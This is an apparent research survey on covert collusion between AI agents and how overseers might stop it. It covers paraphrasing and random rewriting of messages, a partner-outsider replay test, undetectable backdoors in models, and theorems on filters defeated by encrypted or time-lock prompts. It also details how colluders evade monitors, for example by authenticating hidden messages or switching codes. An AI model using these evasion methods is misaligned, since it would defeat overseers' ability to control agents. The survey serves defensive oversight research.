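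At that setting, the detector flagged one of the 104 answers with hidden synonyms and one of 104 clean answers, so it did no better than guessing. An overseer that rewrote half of the answers, chosen by coin flip, would have stopped about 52 of the messages but also rewritten half of the clean answers. At a more sensitive setting, the detector did better than chance. It stopped 72 messages and rewrote 35 clean answers, whereas rewriting that same share of all answers at random would have stopped about 35 messages.

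A detector can also push colluders towards the codes it misses. Dimgba and Williams simulated senders that switched between two hiding methods whenever a message failed. After the first switch, the senders delivered 19 or 20 bits per round, up from 10, all hidden in synonyms, which the detector was worse at recognising. The gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An overseer that intervenes on randomly chosen messages at least does not systematically ignore any code.

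Randomness in the rewriting didn't help remove more messages. When the rewriting model picked its words at random, 3.2% of the hidden messages survived intact, compared with 1% when it always picked the most probable words. Some bits of the other messages may also have survived.

### Testing how the receiver reacts

An honest receiver should react the same way to two wordings with the same meaning, but a receiver that relies on a code may not. In the partner-outsider test, Denamganaï compares the suspected partner with an outsider, which is a fresh copy of the partner's model with the same role and public history but none of the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.

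The test used a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all run by DeepSeek V4 Flash. In each of ten hourly rounds, each seller could send the other sellers one message. In the markets with a code, one seller used the first letter of its message to tell its partner whether to hold or lower its price. A script wrote that seller's messages, so the letter was independent of the meaning.

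For each condition, Denamganaï sampled 40 messages from ten markets and replayed the partner's recorded prompt, collecting five replies to the original message, five to a paraphrase, and another five to the original to measure how much the answers varied by chance. Each reply was classed as lowering, holding, raising or withdrawing the price. The score is the total variation distance between the replies to the two wordings, minus the chance variation. A score of 0 means the wording made no difference, and 1 means it changed the reply completely. The test result is the partner's score minus the outsider's.

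| Condition | Result | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Code, stated intention agrees with it | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Code, stated intention contradicts it | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

The test therefore separated the markets with a code from those without one, which the monitors that only read messages had failed to do. Several controls support the result. In 84% to 92% of cases, the most common action in the replays was the one originally recorded. The paraphrases changed the first letter in 236 of 240 cases and, according to a judge model, kept the meaning in 231. The judge's ratings are weaker evidence, because the judge was the same model as the paraphraser and had only narrowly passed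 its validation.

The experiment covered one market and one model. The researcher had told the agents to use the code, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would find codes that agents develop themselves. The colluders also didn't know about the test. The outsider is a copy of the partner's model, so it would share any convention the model had learned in training, and the test could miss that convention.

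Another limitation is that detecting a code with this test takes more work than preventing its use. The test registers a code only if the paraphrase destroys it, so the overseer could have erased any code it finds by delivering the paraphrase instead of the original. Erasing the code in 40 messages takes 40 paraphrases, while the test also takes 1,200 replies from the partner and the outsider. Those replies give the overseer evidence about which agent was acting on the code.

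### How many trials a test needs

The interval around 0.59 implies a standard deviation of about 0.54 between messages. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, the overseer needs roughly

(2.8 × 0.54 / δ)² ≈ 2.3 / δ² messages.

The overseer would need 7 messages to detect an effect of 0.59, about 58 for 0.2 and 230 for 0.1. If the colluders used their code in only one message in ten, the effect would shrink to 0.059 and the overseer would need about 670 messages and 20,000 replies. These numbers are probably too low, because messages from the same market resemble each other. An overseer that tested 1,000 honest pairs at this significance level would also wrongly accuse about 25 of them.

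An overseer that already replaces wordings at random could check, on live traffic, whether the receiver's bids depend on the randomly chosen wording. This test takes less work than a replay and can find a fixed code, but not one that the colluders scramble with shared random numbers. Each wording then means "bid low" half the time, so over many messages the bids show no relation to the wording. A replay avoids this problem if it reproduces everything the receiver knew, including the shared random numbers, and changes only the wording.

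Agents also must not know when the overseer is testing them. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) proves that random audits give an unbiased estimate of violations only if agents can't tell before they act which cases the auditor has selected.

### When hidden messages are authenticated

As Schroeder de Witt noted, colluders that authenticate their hidden messages can defeat an overseer that poses as one of them, because the receiver ignores any signal its partner didn't send.

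Backes and Cachin's *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks* models such tests formally. The overseer can send the receiver any message and learn how the receiver interprets it. Their schemes withstand these tests except when the overseer constructs a different message with the same hidden content and checks whether it causes the same unusual reaction. Hopper's *On Steganographic Chosen Covertext Security* removes this exception for every channel on which efficient programs can hide messages securely at all, under a standard assumption from public-key cryptography.

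Denamganaï expects authentication to defeat the partner-outsider test as well, but Hopper's theorem doesn't imply this, because it assumes that the overseer can't resend the exact message under suspicion. Hopper calls that attack impossible to defeat. In the partner-outsider test, the overseer resends that message and compares the receiver's reaction with its reaction to a paraphrase. A receiver that ignores the paraphrase may still react differently to the original, and the overseer would see the difference. To hide it, the receiver would also have to recognise the replay.

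Authentication doesn't protect hidden messages from random replacement, so replacement can work even when a test finds nothing. With authentication, the receiver can notice that something is wrong with a message but can't recover the bit that the overseer discarded. The limit of 1 − H(*q*/2) applies to every code the colluders could use for a one-bit signal, including authenticated ones, because it depends only on the overseer's coin flips. Backes and Cachin expressly exclude attempts to disrupt the hidden channel from their guarantee.

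## Removing a backdoor without finding it

Replacing or rewriting messages doesn't stop agents that collude without sending any. Suppose both manufacturers license their purchasing agents from the same software company, where a dishonest engineer has planted a backdoor in the model. When a steel tender contains a secret pattern, such as a particular combination of final digits in the weights and lot numbers, both agents bid 100,000 euros less than usual. The broker who types up the tenders knows the pattern and decides which ones contain it. The agents bid honestly on every other tender, so testing them on a thousand old tenders doesn't reveal the backdoor.

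### What an overseer can learn by examining the model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proved that a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. The paper studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time program can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage.

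If the overseer can only send the model queries and read its answers, a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor with any training method, assuming only that one-way functions exist. Without the trainer's secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, because finding one would amount to forging a digital signature. Accuracy tests therefore give the same results for both models. Reading the model's code doesn't help to find such an input either, though it may reveal the signature check, which this construction doesn't hide.

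Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem for overseers with access to all the weights covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer while keeping its random first weights fixed. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. To plant the backdoor, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers and still runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. A bank that demanded proof of correct training would still be deceived unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

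This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature-based one lacks. Anyone who sees one altered application next to the original can alter others in the same way. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can efficiently find manipulations at least as strong as the key holder's, so the key gives no special power.

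### The 2026 result for standard image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) showed that backdoors in ordinary pretrained image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, can also be undetectable to overseers with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that Sparse PCA detection is hard. In this problem, a program receives random vectors and must decide whether they vary equally in every direction or slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. If the direction involves 20 of 400 coordinates, there are more than 10^33 ways to choose them. Researchers believe that no efficient program does much better than guessing when the extra variation is weak enough.

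Under this assumption, every efficient detector's advantage tends to zero as the network's layers get wider. This is a weaker guarantee than a negligible advantage, because the advantage may shrink slowly enough to remain useful at realistic widths. The clean model in the comparison is also a special one, made by adding a little random noise to some of the original model's weights. Choudhary and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the model's confidence and the amount of noise, the noise changes almost none of the model's predictions. The theorem doesn't rule out a test that detects the noise itself, but such a test would also flag harmless models.

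Three published detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 in the experiments. Simply checking accuracy might have done better. On one set of images, the noisy clean versions of ResNet-18 classified 86.8% correctly and the backdoored versions 78.3%, so a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could have caught many of the backdoored ones. For the vision transformer, the gap was 0.2 percentage points.

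*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the case of purchasing agents. It shows how to hide a backdoor from an overseer who has all the weights, whatever the training method, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their models before releasing them. The method requires one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. The paper extends the method to language models by hiding the trigger in the wording of a prompt. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such obfuscation far from practical.

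All these results assume an overseer with limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues removed that assumption for networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers to *m*. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. Ignoring logarithmic factors, any detector's advantage is then at most about √(*m*/*n*), or 1% if *n* is 10,000 times *m*. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, so a model might value 10 tonnes of steel about the same as 500 tonnes. Unlimited computing power doesn't expose the backdoor because honest models of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but only the dishonest trainer can find them efficiently. Language models don't have this kind of first layer.

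### Retraining and smoothing

An overseer can try to damage a backdoor without looking for it, for example by training the model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that it computes the same function but further training with gradient descent, the usual method, doesn't change it. Choudhary and colleagues' backdoors don't have this protection, yet retraining on 1% of the original data left the trigger's success rate above 99% in two cases. In another, it reduced the rate from 60.8% to 21.9%.

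Smoothing instead averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. This defeats any trigger small compared with the alterations. However, a trainer who knows how large the alterations will be can choose a larger trigger. Larger alterations also make the model less accurate on inputs without a trigger.

### Correcting a faulty addition program

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* offers a defence with a proof, based on work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program *P* adds and subtracts numbers modulo 1,000, which means it keeps only the last three digits. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and computes

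C(x, y) = P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) ).

To add 437 and 285 with *u* = 618, the user first asks for 437 + 618, which is 55 modulo 1,000. Then 285 − 618 gives 667, and 55 + 667 gives the correct answer, 722. The user never asks the program for 437 + 285, so it doesn't matter whether the program gets that sum wrong.

All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, so one run is less reliable than asking directly. But the user can repeat it with new values of *u* and take the most common result, without learning which sums the program gets wrong. With 101 runs the chance of error is at most about 1%, and with 301 it is below one in 10,000.

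This version works only because the errors are scattered. An attacker could make the first step always fail by corrupting every sum that contains 437, which is only about 0.2% of all sums. To prevent this, each question the user asks must look, on its own, like a random ordinary input.

### Security as agreement with a clean model

To define security, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* compares the result of the defence with a clean model that the defender would be happy to use, such as one from an honest training run. For each task *D*, the defender has a distribution of clean models, G_D, that doesn't depend on the supplied model *f*. A mitigator is a program that may query *f* and may also use labelled examples, which are inputs with their correct answers. It is secure if, for every *f* with an error rate of at most ε₀, its output model *g* satisfies two conditions:

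- **Security.** The distribution of *g* differs from G_D by only a negligible amount.
- **Accuracy.** The error rate of *g* is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

In the strictest version, the difference is the largest advantage that any detector, however powerful, could have in telling *g* from a clean model. A dishonest supplier can choose whether its model is accurate enough to qualify, but almost nothing else about the model affects the result. The overseer doesn't have to trust the supplier, because it can check the model's accuracy using a number of labelled examples proportional to 1/ε₀².

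The mitigator must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the overseer could discard *f* and train a new one. A global mitigator produces a whole clean model, while a local one produces only a clean answer to a single question, which can take far fewer resources.

### Valuing a tender without showing it to the model

Suppose the purchasing agent's model uses 20 numbers, such as weight and delivery distance, to estimate the value of a steel lot, and the true value is close to a linear function of those numbers. A tender with the secret pattern is worth 1,000,000 euros, but the model values it at 900,000.

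The local mitigator draws a random lot, then a second on the line from the tender through the first. Suppose the two lots are 8 and 10 units from the tender and the model values them at 1,080,000 and 1,100,000 euros. The value rises by 10,000 euros per unit, so the tender must be worth 1,000,000. The overseer gets this answer without showing the model the tender or knowing what the pattern is.

The supplier can't prepare for these questions because each lot is, on its own, an ordinary random lot. Corrupting many of them would make the model inaccurate on ordinary lots, and it would fail the accuracy test. If the supplier has corrupted 1% of all possible lots and the other valuations are exact, a pair includes a corrupted lot at most 2% of the time. The median of the estimates from 21 pairs is wrong only if at least 11 of the pairs include a corrupted lot. The probability of that is less than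 one in a trillion.

When choosing the second lot, the mitigator picks distant points more often, so that this lot is as evenly spread as the first. If the overseer instead picked points evenly along the line, and the tender were at the centre of a 20-dimensional ball, half of the picks would fall within half the radius of the centre. That region holds only about a millionth of the ball's volume, so a supplier could corrupt all of it without any noticeable loss of accuracy. Smoothing has the same weakness in a more severe form, since all its questions are close to the suspicious input.

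Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. In this example, if the model is off by 1,000 euros on each lot, the estimate can be off by up to 9,000. In general, the error grows in proportion to *n*, the number of quantities the value depends on. The supplier can choose where the answer falls within that margin, so a planted discount of 9,000 euros could survive even though one of 100,000 would not.

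The overseer can reduce this influence by rounding. If it adds a random offset and rounds to a grid 20 times as coarse as the error margin, the result differs from the clean model's at most 5% of the time. Alternatively, if the true values contain only harmless random noise, the overseer can use labelled examples to measure and subtract the supplier's bias. The supplier can no longer push the average estimate for a chosen tender up or down, though it can still make the estimates more variable.

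### Polynomials and yes-or-no rules

The same method works for polynomials of degree *d*, with *d* + 1 lots on a line instead of two. For yes-or-no decisions, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives a global mitigator for what it calls Fourier-heavy functions. Suppose an agent accepts an order unless it is both late and over budget. If *a* is +1 for an order on time and −1 for a late one, and *b* is +1 for one within budget and −1 otherwise, the rule is

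f(a, b) = ½ (1 + a + b − ab),

where +1 means accept and −1 means refuse. Any yes-or-no rule is a weighted sum of such products, and it is Fourier-heavy if none of the weights is small except those that are exactly zero. Here every weight is ½ in size.

A sufficiently accurate model reveals which products have large true weights. In this example, a true weight of ½ appears as at least 0.33, and a true weight of zero appears as at most 0.17. The mitigator queries the model to find the products with large weights, then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from labelled examples. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list, so the supplier has practically no influence on the final rule.

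In the table, *s* is a security setting that the overseer raises to make failure less likely, and τ is the smallest nonzero weight.

| True task is close to | Queries to the model | Labelled examples | Learning from scratch | Growth of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A linear function | proportional to *s*, whatever *n* is | none | at least in proportion to *n* examples | about *n* |
| A polynomial of degree *d* | proportional to *d* × *s* | none | a number of examples that grows like a power of *n* proportional to *d* | about (*nd*²)^*d* |
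| A Fourier-heavy function | polynomial in *n*, 1/τ and *s* | more as τ shrinks, hardly dependent on *n* | for some such rules, probably impossible in polynomial time | slight |

The guarantee requires inputs to be spread evenly over the possible values. For yes-or-no rules, it also requires the supplied model's error rate to be at most (τ/12)², which is one error in 576 for the rule about late orders. For decision trees with 100 yes-or-no inputs and a depth of about seven, the guaranteed weight τ is only 0.02, so the model may err at most once in 360,000 decisions, an accuracy that few models of real business decisions reach.

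### Tasks without structure

In every case, the overseer has to know something about the true task, for example that value is roughly linear in weight. This is the method's only security assumption, and if it is false, the guarantee fails. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* uses a theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that some such knowledge is necessary. If a learning method has to work for every distribution of inputs, querying even a perfectly honest model improves on learning from random examples by at most a constant factor.

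Some tasks have no structure for a mitigator to exploit, even if the inputs are evenly spread. One example is a table that holds a random yes or no for each of the roughly one million 20-bit inputs. A mitigator can't correct a corrupted entry from the others because the entries are unrelated. With 50,000 labelled examples and 50,000 queries, it can learn at most 100,000 entries and has to guess the rest. Someone without the model could do as well on average with about 200,000 labelled examples. Mitigation therefore reduces the data needed by at most a small factor compared with learning from scratch.

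### Defence that is possible but too hard to compute

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines how well a defender can detect a backdoor trigger by checking each input as it arrives. In its game, an attacker chooses a task and an honest function *f*. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with *f* on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which.

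With unlimited computing power, the defender's best probability of winning is about

1 − (constant) × V × ε,

or one half if that is larger. V is the VC dimension of the class of functions, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers.

Suppose V is 1,000 and the attacker changes one answer in a million. The defender draws a sample of about 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect function and learns a new function from them. The defender then uses the new function to predict the answer on the suspicious input. At least four in five such samples contain no altered answer. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspect function. The defender wins at least about 98% of the time.

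The general form of this defence takes exponential time, but it becomes efficient for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. Some classes, such as decision trees, are even easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends at a leaf with the answer. If a tree has 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep. An alteration that affects very few inputs requires a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one, so the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches.

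Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. The attacker can change just one of a circuit's 2^*n* answers, and no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because V grows only polynomially while ε shrinks exponentially.

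The negative result is more relevant to colluding agents. The defences above assume that the trigger is chosen at random, but a dishonest engineer can choose one that suits the backdoor, which makes the engineer at least as hard to stop as an attacker with a random trigger. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI systems that behave well only during training, since the inputs on which they misbehave might not be random. They also note that a defender who knows how the model was made may succeed where one who sees only the finished model fails. In their construction, for example, the original secret key would reveal the trigger.

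### What carries over to purchasing agents

An overseer could use self-correction on an agent's numerical estimates. If steel values are close to linear, a program between the model and the auction could compute each bid from the model's valuations of random lots. This would remove the 100,000-euro discount whether the trigger came in the tender or in a message from the other agent, because the model would see neither the tender nor the message.

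Real tenders may not meet the theorem's conditions, though. They probably cluster around a few common sizes, so a supplier could make the model accurate on those and wrong everywhere else. To notice this, the overseer would need correct values for lots that nobody has sold. The theorems also treat the model as a fixed function, whereas an agent with memory might recognise a series of strange lots as a test and adapt its answers. The overseer would therefore have to use a fresh copy of the agent for every question.

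Labelled examples can mislead the overseer too. The proofs assume that the attacker controls the model but not the task. In a market, the correct values would naturally come from past prices, and if the manufacturers have been colluding for years, those prices are already too low. A model that reproduces them would pass the accuracy test, and the mitigator would treat the collusive price as clean and preserve it.

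Most of what language agents produce has no suitable structure. Nobody can add two negotiating emails to get the right reply to a third, and a majority vote among 101 different replies is meaningless when all of them are acceptable. The idea of a clean answer that doesn't depend on the supplier still applies, and a fixed message format with public tie-breaking can provide such an answer for routine bookings.

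For free text, the overseer could paraphrase whatever the agent reads. As with hidden messages, an ideal paraphraser would erase a trigger in the wording but not one in the meaning. The trigger in Kalavasis and colleagues' language-model backdoors is in the wording. They also say they can modify their backdoors to withstand the defences they discuss.

If none of this works, the manufacturers can still train their own language models from scratch, though few steel buyers could afford to. Licensing the two agents from unrelated companies would be much cheaper. If only one agent has a backdoor, only that agent's bid drops, and the other manufacturer wins the steel at the usual price.

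## When detection and mitigation are equally hard

Correcting a model's bids, paraphrasing messages and fixing their format can all prevent harm without detecting its source. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves that when each input has only one correct answer, a defence that mitigates attacks exists exactly when a defence that detects them does, but when inputs have many correct answers, mitigation can be possible where detection isn't. The theorems are about inputs that an attacker crafts to make an honestly trained model err, so applying them to collusion takes some care.

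### The game between attacker and defender

Suppose a steel buyer trains a model to accept or refuse offers, and a supplier tries to write a bad offer that the model will accept. The game has three moves:

1. The trainer draws labelled examples, trains a model *f* and shows it to the attacker. It may keep some private notes.
2. The attacker studies *f* and sends a batch of inputs.
3. The defender, who is on the trainer's side, responds. In defence by detection, it only decides whether to flag the batch. In defence by mitigation, it also gives its own answers, using the private notes and, if it likes, some fresh examples.

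The trainer, attacker and defender all run in polynomial time, and the attacker and defender use far fewer examples than the trainer. Without the limit on examples, the defender could train a much better model for every batch.

A successful defence has to meet three requirements, which depend on a tolerated error rate ε and a failure probability δ:

- **Correctness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, *f* errs on at most a fraction ε of natural inputs.
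- **Completeness.** The defender flags a batch of natural inputs with probability at most δ, give or take a negligible amount.
- **Soundness.** For every efficient attacker, the probability that more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong and the defender raises no flag is at most δ, again up to a negligible amount. In detection, these are the answers of *f*. In mitigation, they are the defender's own.

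With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, an attacker who sends 1,000 offers may get more than ten wrong answers past the defender at most one time in 20.

In this game, a detector may ignore a failed attack, because soundness only concerns inputs on which *f* is wrong. A mitigator may refuse to answer by raising the flag. Any detector can therefore serve as a mitigator by returning the answers of *f* with its flag, so mitigation is never harder than detection under these definitions. Similarly, an overseer who can hold messages can use a good detector to block collusion.

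### Why a single correct answer makes them equivalent

The defender can turn a mitigator into a detector by comparing its answers with those of *f*. If *f* accepts an offer that the mitigator refuses, only one of them can be right. The mitigator is reliable, so *f* has probably made a mistake. On natural offers, both are nearly always right, so they seldom disagree and the comparison raises few false alarms.

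In the proof, the detector flags a batch if the mitigator does or if the two sets of answers differ on more than a fraction 4ε of the inputs. The detector's guarantees are somewhat weaker, since it may let through batches with an error rate of up to 7ε and its false-alarm probability can rise to 8δ. If the mitigator's bounds were 1% and 0.5%, the detector's would be 7% and 4%. But the detector needs hardly any more computing time or data than the mitigator. Gluch and Goldwasser contrast this with a related 2022 result by Florian Tramèr, which covers only small changes to an input and uses a computationally inefficient conversion.

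The equivalence need not contradict *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which removes backdoors without detecting them. Gluch and Goldwasser explain that they assume an honest trainer, while a backdoor comes from a dishonest one. The two papers also use "detection" in different senses. When the corrected value of a steel tender is 1,000,000 euros and the model's own value is 900,000, an overseer who compares them can see that something is wrong with that tender, but can't find the backdoor by examining the model before such a tender arrives.

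### Tasks where both succeed and tasks where both fail

The equivalence doesn't show whether either defence exists for a given task. In the paper's October 2026 version, retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch and colleagues give examples of classification tasks that a defender can protect and others that it can't.

One task the defender can protect is learning a threshold. Suppose the buyer accepts every lot above a certain weight, and the model has to learn that weight from 1,000 random lots between 0 and 100 tonnes. The model can only be wrong about lots whose weight falls between the heaviest refused example and the lightest accepted one, a gap of about 0.2 tonnes on average. If the defender flags every lot in that gap, it catches every error and inconveniences about 0.2% of honest suppliers, however much computing power the attacker has.

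The opposite example uses public-key encryption. Suppose every offer contains a decision twice, once in plain text and once encrypted, and the encrypted copy determines the correct answer. In natural offers the copies agree, so a model that reads the plain text is always right. An attacker can send offers whose plain copy is random. A defender that can't break the encryption doesn't know whether the copies agree, so it can't tell these offers from natural ones or do better than guessing on them. Gluch and colleagues show that one can alter any yes-or-no task in a similar way without changing the answers to natural inputs.

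They also prove that, for any classification task that a small enough program can learn, either some attack fools every defender up to a certain size or some defence withstands every attacker up to a certain size. The winning program may need to be as large as the square of the size of the programs it beats, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### A task with many correct answers

Comparing agents' answers does not help detect collusion when an input has many correct answers. Two honest agents that each choose among eight equally likely wordings will give different answers seven times out of eight, so a detector that flagged every difference would flag most honest traffic.

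This only shows that one way of building a detector fails. To show that every way can fail, Gluch and Goldwasser constructed an artificial task, which can be pictured using stamps. Each training example contains a signed stamp that only the issuer can make. A question of level *k* is a certificate that *k* different stamps exist, and a correct answer is a certificate for at least √*k* (rounded down) more. Certificates don't reveal the stamps behind them, so nobody can collect stamps by reading certificates. Half of the questions are encrypted with a scheme that lets a model compute an encrypted answer without learning the question.

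If we ignore constants, a model trained on 10,000 examples has 10,000 stamps and can answer questions up to about level 9,900. That is more than enough for natural questions, because each level is half as common as the one below it. Fewer than one natural question in a quadrillion is above level 50.

Every answer is also a valid question of a higher level. The attacker can start at level 1 and feed the model its own answers until, within about 200 rounds, it has a certificate that the model can't improve on. The attacker then encrypts this certificate and sends it as a question. The model's answer will be wrong, but no efficient detector can distinguish the question from a natural encrypted one. Without the encryption, any detector would immediately flag a question of level 10,000.

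A mitigator can collect about 200 new stamps, run the strengthened model on the encrypted question, and return a correct answer without learning the level. The attacker can't prepare a harder question because it can get high-level certificates only from the weaker model and can't draw enough examples to make its own.

In general, mitigation needs only about √*K* fresh examples after training with *K*. Detection remains impossible even if the detector can draw any polynomial number of examples and the attacker can draw only a small, fixed number. The detector can't read the question, so more data doesn't help it.

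### What the defender adds after the input arrives

In this construction the defender draws the extra stamps after the question arrives, but Gluch and Goldwasser point out that the trainer could have drawn them earlier and kept them in its private notes. The construction depends on the attacker practising on one model and then facing a slightly stronger one it has never seen. Gluch and Goldwasser still prefer to count the extra stamps as part of the response, since companies are shifting computing resources from training models to running them.

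Gluch and Goldwasser's April 2025 version contains only the task based on examples. The July 2025 revision adds a second task, based on running time, in which mitigation takes much less time than training. The October 2026 version has both tasks but frames them differently, contrasting a model fixed in advance, which can't answer every input an attacker could produce, with an "active" defence that works on the one input it receives.

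The assumptions are considerably stronger than the existence of one-way functions. The first task requires

- fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data, in a variant where any name can serve as a public key,
- short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check, and
- signatures so secure that nobody can forge even a second signature on a message already signed.

The second task uses the same kind of encryption. It also uses problems that many processors in parallel can't solve faster than one, and proofs that can be extended as a long computation proceeds. The 2026 version also assumes that the encryption scheme has a well-defined set of encrypted texts on which computing always gives the right result.

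These theorems use an artificial task, certificates about stamps. They show that detection and mitigation can differ in difficulty when a task has many correct answers, but they don't show that this happens with purchase orders or negotiation emails.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Other work does not assume an honest trainer. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study a filter placed in front of an untrusted language model. The filter should block prompts that lead to harmful answers and let harmless prompts through. Their revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), puts more emphasis on filters that have less computing power than the model.

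Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to create but can't be opened without a set amount of computation. The model can do that much computation, but the filter can't. The model and the person writing the prompts don't need to share a secret.

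An overseer could get around this theorem by spending as much computing time as the receiver. If a puzzle takes ten seconds to open, a filter limited to one second can't open it, but an overseer that holds the message for ten seconds can. This doubles the computing time for every message, and Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would ensure that such a capable filter was itself safe.

Giving the filter more computing time doesn't help against the two variants in the 2025 version by Ball and colleagues. If the model shares a secret key with the person writing the prompts, every polynomial-time filter fails, assuming only that one-way functions exist. If the model instead has a public key that the filter also knows, every such filter still fails, assuming public-key encryption exists.

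Filters on the model's answers face a similar barrier, even when they have more computing power than the model. The proof for this case assumes a kind of harm that neither the filter nor the model can measure, as with a business plan whose damage only becomes apparent years later. The theorem doesn't apply if an overseer can easily recognise a harmful answer.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Taken literally, this goes further than the theorems, which show that each kind of filter can be defeated by some model. The models in the proofs are also contrived. Ball and colleagues reply that a regulator without access to a model's weights needs a filter that works for any model. They also tested two small filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of them and ShieldGemma missed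 79%. Those failure rates are high, but they are better evidence about two modest filters, now old, than about time-lock puzzles.

### Filters that change what they pass on

Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite prompts. They prove that if some watermark survives a certain class of edits, then for some model there is a source of harmful prompts that survive every efficient filter limited to those edits.

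How much this theorem matters to an overseer depends on which edits are in the class. A filter that swaps a few synonyms may well be in it. One that replaces the whole message with a standard form probably isn't, because hardly any watermark would survive that. The class also can't include every edit that preserves a text's quality, because no watermark survives all of those under the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues' theorem. The earlier theorem therefore rules out light rewriting as a defense but not thorough rewriting, at least where the overseer can accept losing some of the meaning.

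The theorems about prompts also require harmless prompts to be varied. A fixed format with few options has too little randomness to hide a puzzle or an encrypted instruction.

### Matching the two games

The table matches the parts of these games with the parts of hidden collusion.

| Part of the game | Crafted inputs | Hidden collusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | Someone who writes inputs for a model | Two or more agents that use a common code |
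| Input | A prompt or an offer | A message from one agent to another |
| Defender | The model's owner, or a filter in front of the model | The overseer who carries the messages |
| Acceptable output | Any correct answer | A message that serves the honest task and tells the receiver nothing more |
| Receiver of the output | An honest user | An accomplice who may have a key |

The main difficulty is deciding which outputs are acceptable. In the game of Gluch and Goldwasser, a referee can decide whether an answer is correct by looking at only the input and the answer. No referee could do this for hidden messages. "Tuesday works for us" is a valid confirmation whether or not its wording encodes a price cap. It is collusive only if the sender would have worded it differently for a different cap, and the referee can't learn that from the one message. A mitigator that passed on every valid confirmation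 unchanged would satisfy Gluch and Goldwasser's definition but wouldn't prevent any collusion.

The accomplice makes the overseer's task harder too. Unlike an honest user, who just reads the answer, an accomplice can use an error-correcting code to recover a message that the overseer has only partly erased. The freight agents can also exchange messages for months and change their code when it stops working, whereas the game ends after one batch.

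### What carries over

**Equivalence with one correct message.** The comparison proof relies only on there being a single correct answer, so it also applies when the rules allow exactly one message in each situation. A fixed format with public tie-breaking can ensure this. Preventing and detecting a forbidden message are then equally hard, because each is as hard as computing the permitted one. An overseer that can work out the right booking can deliver it in place of the agent's message, or compare the two and flag any difference. If the right booking depends on a production schedule that the overseer can't see, neither method works. This kind of detector won't notice agents that collude while following the rules.

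The theorems of Ball and colleagues about secret and public keys apply almost word for word to collusion between agents, because the prompt writer and the model act as colluders and the filter as an overseer that can read and block messages. For transcripts, these theorems add little to what Hopper and colleagues proved in 2002. The time-lock theorem adds more. It implies that, without sharing a secret or agreeing on a key first, colluders can get an instruction past an overseer that has less computing power than the receiver. The receiver must still be a model that opens time-lock puzzles and acts on them, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely ordinary training is to produce one.

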